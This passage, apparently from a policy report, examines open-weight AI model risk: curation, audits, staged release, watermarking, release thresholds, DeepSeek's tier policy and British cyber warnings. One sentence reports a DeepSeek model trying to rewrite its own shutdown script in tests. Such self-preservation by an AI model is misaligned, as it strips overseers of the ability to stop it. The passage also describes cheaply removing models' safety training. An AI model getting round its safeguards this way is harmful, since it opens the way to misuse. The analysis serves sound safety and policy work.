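The institute also rated the methods, describing the ratings as the best guesses of technical researchers on its Safeguards team. It named data curation and full-access audits as two of the most important. Curation lowers the risk of a release, and audits measure that risk so the developer can decide whether to go ahead. Both suit open weights unusually well, because users can't switch off a gap in a model's knowledge and an audit accounts for changes they might make later.

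AISI accepted that future research could change its judgement. The case for curation has weakened since then. It rested partly on *Deep Ignorance*, which institute staff had helped write and which had come out only three weeks earlier. O'Brien now thinks filtering is not enough by itself, and removing security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training barely reduced its hacking ability. The case for audits has held up better, because an audit is useful whether or not a particular safeguard works, and should reveal a safeguard that fails.

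### Options between closed and open

A developer can also give people partial access to a model before publishing the weights, or instead of publishing them. The most detailed treatment is in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which Casper and colleagues published in a machine-learning journal in March 2026. It describes 16 unsolved problems in five areas: training data, tamper-resistant training, tampering tests, staged release and tracing. Institute staff are 4 of its 22 authors, and the rest come from universities, companies and non-profits. The paper does not set out government policy.

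The simplest kind of staged release is a trial. The developer lets a small group use the model through its service, watches for unexpected uses and improves the safeguards before it admits more people. It can also let the group fine-tune the model on its servers. Casper and colleagues note that a developer running such a trial will usually not want to restrict the fine-tuning data, because it wants to see how people would misuse the weights. But an attacker who expects the weights to be released next month can wait, so a trial is more likely to reveal careless or unforeseen misuse than planned attacks.

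In 2025 the paper surveyed the documentation of ten popular model families and found no mention of staged release. Two Chinese developers have since tried it. Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before publishing the weights, and Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service for twelve days before publishing its weights. That gives defenders very little time to use a new model to find software flaws and get the fixes installed.

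*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggests giving the weights of the riskiest useful models only to researchers whose credentials the developer has checked. The medical databases dbGaP and UK Biobank already work this way. Researchers could instead use a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can experiment with a model without receiving the weights. A sandbox is safer, because one careless or dishonest person with a downloaded copy can make it permanently public. But a sandbox may not allow research that needs direct access to the weights.

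In a split deployment, the developer publishes some of the model's layers and keeps the rest on its own servers. The user's computer runs the public layers and sends the resulting activations to those servers, which finish the calculation. The developer can then refuse service to someone who misuses the model. Splitting the model makes it slower, because the two computers have to communicate for every token. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 50 seconds longer. An attacker may also be able to train a replacement for the missing layers. This is easy when the hidden part is small, but nobody knows how much harder it gets as the model or the developer's share of it grows.

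Hardware locking ties a model to approved chips, which check that they are allowed to run it. It requires specialised, secure hardware that smaller developers and users may not be able to afford. Another option, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer publishes an encrypted model, but only the developer can encrypt questions for it. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is tens of thousands of times larger. Casper and colleagues expect both techniques to be useful only in niche applications, if at all.

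Models released in these ways are not open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. The developer keeps some control, and users lose some of the benefits of open weights, such as a hospital's assurance that nobody can withdraw a model it depends on.

A developer can also publish the weights under a licence that forbids harmful uses, but this does little to stop people who ignore it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were put to Chinese military use, which their licence prohibited.

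Withdrawing a model works well only when the weights are closed. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Even if only one download in a thousand led to a lasting copy, there would be more than 3,000 new copies every month.

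### Tracing models after release

Tracing methods can help show which model someone used and how people had altered it, but they can't stop a published model from doing harm. AISI compares these methods to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which are useful even though criminals can sometimes avoid leaving them.

A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a model. Some watermarks depend on how the program that runs the model picks each word, so a user can remove them by changing that program. Developers can build more durable ones into the weights, either by training the model to respond in an unusual way to a secret prompt or by adding a faint pattern to the weights directly.

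In a simple version of the second method, the developer raises or lowers every weight by a tiny amount, following a secret random pattern. To check a suspect model, the developer multiplies each weight by the matching entry in the pattern and adds up the results. The positive and negative results nearly cancel out in an unmarked model, but the mark adds a small positive amount to each one. With n weights and changes that are a fraction f of a typical weight, the total for a marked model is about f × √n standard deviations above zero. For a billion weights and changes of one part in a thousand, that is about 32 standard deviations, which chance could not plausibly explain.

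Casper and colleagues report that some marks of this kind resist removal well, but someone can still remove them through distillation, which doesn't copy any weights, or by combining several kinds of modification. Many watermarks meant to appear in a model's output disappear after ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compressing the weights.

Other methods need no watermark. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's weights close to their original values, so researchers can test whether one model descends from another by comparing their weights. They have reconstructed family trees of models this way. Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, with perhaps thousands of new models arriving every day. The methods are also less reliable for models that combine the weights of several parents.

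A site could use such comparisons to find copies of an abusive image model that users had uploaded under new names. Tracing is much less useful against someone who never shares their altered model, because investigators would have only the model's output or a seized computer to work with.

Casper and colleagues also discuss proof of training, in which a developer uses cryptography to prove facts about how it trained a model without revealing the data. In principle, a company could prove that it had left out a certain kind of harmful text, so outsiders would not have to trust its announcement. But producing such proofs for a model trained on trillions of tokens currently takes far too much computing power.

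### An imagined model near a threshold

Suppose a developer wants to publish a new model. The developer has filtered biology out of the pretraining data and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. In ordinary tests, the model answers almost no questions about pathogens, and it is slightly better at attacking networks than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The developer has decided not to publish any model that would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, which is also the threshold for OpenAI's "High" level.

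The ordinary biology tests provide very little evidence of whether the model has reached that threshold, because users can remove its refusals. Testers should therefore remove the refusals first, then fine-tune the model on relevant papers and let it search for more. They should also combine these attacks, since every defence in *Deep Ignorance* failed against fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the missing biology. Then they should do the same to the best existing open-weight models, which OpenAI did not do when it tested gpt-oss.

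| Result after tampering | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Novices get little help in biology, and the model adds little to the hacking tools that people can already download | Publication |
| The model finds serious flaws in common software that existing open-weight models miss | Delay, while defenders use the model to find and fix them |
| The biology results are close to the threshold, or the testers had too little time or data | Delay, for more tests |
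| Novices get meaningful help with a known biological threat, and no existing open-weight model gives as much | Refusal |

Delaying a release is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to prepare defences. Defences against biological threats take much longer to prepare than software fixes, so a test result that would justify delaying release because of hacking risks may justify refusing release when the risks are biological. The developer can reconsider a refusal if defences improve, and in the meantime it can offer the model through a monitored service or publish a weaker one.

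Testers also have to decide how many failed attempts are enough. If a model fails all n attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Twelve failures in a row can't rule out a success rate of 20%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300. A successful network attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $42. At that price, 300 attempts would cost about $13,000, which a developer of large models can easily afford. Laboratory trials with human novices are far slower and more expensive, so the evidence will tend to be weakest in biology, where a mistake could do the most damage.

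The hardest result to act on, which the table omits, would be that a new model gives novices dangerous help, but no more than a model that is already public. Publishing the new model would then add little risk, since anyone who wanted such help could get it from the older one. The risk could still rise somewhat if the new model were cheaper to run or easier to use. A developer who applies a fixed threshold would refuse to publish, while one who looks only at added risk would probably go ahead.

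### The dispute over restricting release

Özcan and colleagues want the conditions for release to tighten as models become more capable. They think many existing models could stay open, but the riskiest might not qualify for any open tier. Their main reason is that publication can't be undone, so waiting for clear evidence of harm could mean acting too late. They also warn that the lack of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety.

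Özcan and colleagues also object to leaving release decisions to each developer. In 2025 Anthropic flagged a potentially high risk that its closed model Opus 4 could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published a version of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that those benchmarks don't measure what Anthropic's risk tests measure, so the example is better evidence of inconsistent standards than of danger from R1.

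In an essay for the news site Transformer, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the same three researchers criticise OpenAI for judging gpt-oss by its own rules, without outside oversight. They note that users have since made hundreds of versions of the model that don't refuse requests. OpenAI had assumed in its tests that users would do this, so these versions don't show that it was wrong to publish. A better reason for common standards is that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

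The think tank's proposal also depends on safeguards that may not be developed. *Beyond the Binary* calls Tamper Attack Resistance promising, but that method left a model barely able to write fluently when Che and colleagues tested it. If tamper resistance doesn't improve, a rule that requires demonstrated safety could keep every highly capable model closed.

Opponents of restrictions argue that a model should be judged by how much risk it adds beyond that of the tools people already have. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. The benefit to research is easier to show. DeepSeek's R1, for example, let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

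Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, one of the paper's 22 authors, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models was preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). The eight highest-scoring models on one prominent leaderboard were all closed at the time. Strict release conditions could increase that concentration if only the largest companies could afford the required tests. Governments could reduce this problem by paying for the tests or by exempting models plainly weaker than those already public.

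In July 2026 dozens of technology companies signed a letter urging the American government not to restrict open models. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*, lists Nvidia, Palantir and OpenAI among the signatories. Harry Godfrey, who speaks for a group of start-ups, said a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). That is a strong objection to banning models that start-ups already use, but a much weaker one to testing new models before release.

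Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models, and he disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

The evidence is mixed on whether defenders need open weights. The selected defenders who got early access to Claude Mythos Preview benefited a great deal without them, but a small company or hospital that wasn't selected may have to rely on an open model. The case for restriction is stronger in biology than in hacking, because few defenders seem to need a model that can explain how to make a pathogen, and a developer could give those few a monitored version.

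In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026), a LessWrong user called danielms argues that the dispute distracts from the more urgent danger of closed frontier models helping to build ever more powerful successors, which open models can't yet do. That may be right about the largest danger, but companies still have to defend their networks against attackers who use open models. Danielms works for a company that serves open models, and most others in the dispute have commercial interests too. Anthropic, for example, sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones.

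The two sides disagree more about the first model to become dangerous in a new way than about ordinary models. Judging that first model only by the risk it adds works badly because small increases can add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned. If each of ten releases is 5% more capable than the one before, none of them adds much, but the last is 63% more capable than the starting model. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but it can keep a model closed, losing the benefits of release, when attackers can already download one that is just as dangerous. A developer could reasonably apply a fixed threshold to the first model to reach a dangerous level and judge later models by the risk they add.

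### Developers outside British control

British rules would not bind the companies that make the strongest open models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable, and all of them are Chinese. If Britain stopped a local company from publishing a weaker model, the company and its users would be worse off, and attackers would download a Chinese model instead. British conditions on release could meaningfully reduce risk only for a model more dangerous than any already public.

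The American government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right points. Britain could require companies that host very large models on British servers to monitor their customers. This would inconvenience amateurs, but a determined attacker could use a host in another country.

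Hedlin wants the United States to develop its own safer open models. Businesses might well switch to them, but attackers would have no reason to as long as they could still download a more capable model or one with weaker safeguards.

China's government does have power over Chinese developers. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the proposal would leave foreigners free to use Chinese models online but increase oversight of transfers of the models themselves. DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, have already completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Before the proposal, in August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not settled the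 balance between them. Controls on technology exports may also serve commercial or strategic aims, so they won't necessarily keep the most dangerous models closed.

Chinese developers have also begun to set their own conditions for release. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models.

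| Tier | Capability in a given area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Extra risk analysis, mitigation and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

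The conditions get stricter as capability rises, much as Özcan and colleagues recommend. But the tiers measure capability relative to other models, so they also reflect the argument about added risk. This creates a weakness at each end of the scale. If a rival published a dangerous model, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek would fall into the lowest tier even if it was dangerous too. And if open models stay about five months behind closed ones, even the strongest open models will usually be in L2, where DeepSeek doesn't have to document a safety margin. In network attacks, for instance, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been in L2 in November because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of it.

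TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that, for every model it plans to publish, DeepSeek will run tests without the filters that protect its online service. This seems to matter because, in a recent test by the outside evaluator Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them (*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). But in a full-access audit, testers would also fine-tune away the model's trained-in refusals.

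The policy leaves a lot to DeepSeek's own judgement. It sets no fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. Liu (2026), writing for the Chinese business news service Yicai, doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with profit.

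Britain has no power over DeepSeek, but it can still influence these decisions. To place a model in a tier, DeepSeek has to know how capable the strongest open and closed models are in each area of risk. The institute's comparisons measure this for hacking. If DeepSeek put a model in too low a tier, the institute's results could show that, though probably only after the weights were public.

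## How officials have used the findings

The clearest official use of the institute's open-weight research is a December 2026 warning to British organisations from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises them on defending their networks. The NCSC used the lag between closed and open-weight models to estimate when anyone would be able to download a model as good at hacking as the newest closed ones. There is less evidence of other uses. Some official warnings came out before the lag study, and others relied on reports of real attacks.

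### The December 2026 warning

The NCSC gave the warning in a 1 December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, after the institute's tests on Zero Energy. The institute had designed this simulated company network with the NCSC, without planting a way in. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the network took five months to build, and AI models broke into it the first time the institute used it. The fastest successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

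GPT-6.2 Astra is a closed-weight model, so the NCSC also needed an estimate of how soon open-weight models would catch up. KBY Technologies reports that the institute estimates a lag of four to six months, and that the NCSC therefore expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. The institute's July study had put the lag at four to seven months, and KBY Technologies doesn't explain the difference.

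GPT-6.2 Astra was released on 17 November 2026, so a lag of four to six months gives a date between mid-March and mid-May 2027. The NCSC's forecast allows much more time than that, and would still be right if the lag were 13 months, about twice the upper figure. That caution makes sense, because the institute had warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat a large jump.

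The NCSC told organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it, and to patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". It also told them to replace internet-facing systems they can't patch, scan or monitor, and to use passkeys where possible. The agency acknowledged that the advice was not new, but the lag estimate gave organisations a rough deadline for following it.

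A deadline matters most to organisations that knew about a weakness and chose not to fix it. A company might have left an old server online because few criminals had the skill to attack it. That decision is harder to justify if criminals will soon be able to download a capable model. The NCSC said that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

It wrote that the Zero Energy results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those below the government's recommended standards, though it expected such attacks to be detectable. The institute had run these tests with the models' safeguards switched off, so for attackers who can't get past those safeguards, the results are a better guide to what AI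 might let them do in 2027 than to what it lets them do now.

### Warnings between June and November 2026

Much of the NCSC's advice came before the lag study, so the study can't have prompted it. In July AISI wrote that its findings underscored the NCSC's existing advice on basic security and defences that use AI. The government gave similar advice when it announced an open letter to business leaders, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. It recommended Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for protection against the most common attacks, and the NCSC's free Early Warning service.

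The institute shared an estimate of the lag before it published the study. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported on 4 June that Andrew Strait, a senior institute official, had said open models might be only five to seven months behind. Financial regulators were seeking more information about frontier AI at the time, but this does not show that any of them acted on the estimate.

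On 22 June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint warning about AI and hacking, in which they wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, was among those who signed it. The agencies did not mention the institute or open-weight models, and they issued the warning about a month before the lag study came out. Nothing in the statement shows whether they had seen the institute's earlier results.

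AISI wrote in July that the April jump in closed-weight models had prompted "international warnings", which probably include the one from the Five Eyes agencies. The agencies' list of actions is very similar to the NCSC's from December. It includes reducing what is exposed to the internet, patching faster and dealing with old systems.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* discussed the Five Eyes warning alongside the release of GLM-5.2, one of the two models in the institute's later lag study. The agencies themselves did not connect their warning to that release.

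The NCSC discussed open models on 24 November, in a post whose title begins *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using programs designed for authorised security testing, which let a model search for weaknesses and exploit them by itself. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks mainly to the wide availability of these programs, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to AI companies' services.

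Martin's article does not mention any of the institute's findings. The NCSC based its account on incidents that organisations in several sectors had reported. One of the programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

The November warning is valuable because it concerns real attacks, while the institute tested models on simulated networks. It also fits the institute's finding that some open-weight models are very cheap to run, since the NCSC described attackers who search exhaustively because trying again costs so little. But the two bodies used different evidence, and their similar conclusions don't show that one relied on the other. The NCSC's explanation also covers both open models and resold access, so it doesn't show how many attacks depended on published weights.

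Two months earlier, the evidence of criminal use had mostly concerned closed-weight models, according to George Balston's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, an 18 September commentary for RUSI, a London defence and security think tank. Attackers may have switched to open models during the autumn. Investigators may also have underestimated the use of open models all along, because misuse of closed models is easier to document. The companies that run closed models can monitor their users and report what they find.

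### British policy

AI minister Kanishka Narayan's speech in October 2026 was accompanied by plans such as exploring stronger protection for essential services. None of the plans set conditions on publishing a model's weights.

Butcher (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the government was also preparing to call for tougher AI security measures and international regulation. These plans came after the lag study, but that doesn't show that the study influenced them. Ministers also had to consider the April jump in closed-weight models and a dispute with Washington over access.

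Protecting essential services is a sensible response to open-weight models, whether or not the institute's research inspired it. A hospital with well-defended computers is safer whichever model an attacker uses. Britain also has far more control over the security of its hospitals than over what Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes.

Another step within Britain's control is to clarify how its investigatory powers, the legal powers to obtain communications and other data, apply to open-weight models. Balston argues that the government should do this before serious criminals use such models routinely.

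A criminal can run an open-weight model privately or pay a company to host it. Balston estimates that the hardware for a model like Kimi K3 would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. For many criminals, using a hosting company would be much cheaper, and investigators might then be able to ask that company for records. Someone who runs the model privately depends on far fewer outsiders.

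Hosting companies could also filter requests, but nothing compels them to. RUSI reports that a review of five prominent hosts' published documentation found none that described a mandatory external filter on every request and answer, though some offered filters that customers could add or configure. A criminal can therefore look for a host that doesn't filter requests, and the model's own refusals may be little obstacle. Balston cites Palisade Research, which removed the safety training from a small Llama model in about five minutes for under a dollar.

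His article is advice to the government, so it isn't evidence of what officials have done, but it does suggest a use for the institute's research on safeguard removal. If people can easily remove a model's own refusals, the government has more reason to consider what hosting companies should check and what records they should keep.

### The joint test with the United States

CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, used the institute's work to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The tests included "The Last Ones", one of the institute's simulated networks. NIST, the part of the US Commerce Department that houses CAISI, published the results on 23 July 2026.

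That month, NIST reported that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the leading American models, while the institute emphasised in its study of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro that the lag had shrunk. The main image on NIST's web page was a chart of results from ExploitBench, the test on which the gap was especially wide.

Both accounts can be right, because a large gap in scores is compatible with a short lag. An official who wants to know whether the United States is ahead can use the gap in scores, which shows how much better the American models are now. The lag in months is more useful to someone defending a network, because it gives a rough idea of when open models might reach the same level.

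The lag study also received press coverage in the United States. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the four-to-seven-month estimate in August, referring to the institute by its old name. The coverage does not show that any official used the finding.

In June David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, according to Axios. His estimate is close to the institute's figures for the gap between open-weight and closed-weight models. The two comparisons overlap because the strongest open models are Chinese, but they are not the same, so the similar numbers don't show that Sacks was using the institute's research.

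The joint test did not become a general condition for releasing open models in the United States. The government's voluntary safety review apparently still excludes them.

### The dispute over access to American models

In September 2026 the institute's access to the best closed-weight models came into doubt when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that only certain American organisations could use the model at first. The institute therefore probably couldn't test it as an ordinary customer either.

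On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

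Kelly (2026) went further than this evidence in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writing that the institute would not get access to the new models and calling this the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Stan reports only that the White House had made the request, that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, and that it had held back Mythos 5.1. OpenAI declined to comment, so the reports establish that the White House asked it to withhold models, but not that it did.

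The Telegraph reported on 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Companies could again give the institute early access without going against the administration's wishes, according to a Reuters article in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters described this as a sign of a softer attitude towards international work on AI safety. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

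The reversal allowed the companies to share their models, but the institute can't compel them to. OpenAI seems to have cooperated afterwards. By 1 December the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. It is less clear whether Anthropic cooperated. The institute's comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 8 December, used Mythos 5, a closed-weight model from June. The institute may have chosen it as the closest match, so this doesn't show that Anthropic was still withholding newer models.

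The American request and the institute's case for measuring the lag were both based on the idea that defenders benefit from a head start. The White House wanted American defenders to get that head start first, which would have left British defenders with less time.

### Why lag estimates depend on this access

To calculate how far open-weight models lag behind closed-weight ones, the institute needs scores for both. Missing or misleading scores can make the lag look longer or shorter than it is.

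Suppose a company releases closed model A in March and a much stronger closed model B in September. In the first case below, the institute never tests B. In the second, it can test B only with its safeguards on, and B refuses so many hacking tasks that it scores no higher than A.

| What happens | True lag | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| An open model matches B the following February, but the institute can compare it only with A | 5 months | 11 months |
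| An open model matches A in October, and B's refusals make it look no better than A | 7 months | 1 month |

In the first case, defenders would think they had more time than they do. In the second, they would think an open model had almost caught up with the frontier when it was far behind. SaferAI's trouble with Claude Opus 4.7's refusals showed that the second problem is realistic.

A short delay does much less damage to the measurement, because the institute can test a closed-weight model a few weeks late and still calculate the correct lag from the release dates. But the delay leaves defenders less time to prepare. If an open-weight model catches up in four to six months, losing 17 days uses up about a tenth of that time.

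For its 2027 forecast, the NCSC needed a recent estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed-weight ones, and a test of the newest closed-weight models without their safeguards. A longer loss of access to those models could leave the agency without such tests. If the institute had been unable to test GPT-6.2 Astra, the NCSC would have had to rely on results from OpenAI or an American agency. Without those results, it might not have learned how well such a model attacks networks until an equally capable open-weight model was available.

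Defenders outside government face the same difficulty. An open-source security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to see how abilities such as finding software flaws are developing. He worried that as Chinese models improve, restrictions on the best American systems could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate new abilities. He could still test the open models once they were released, but attackers would have them by then too.
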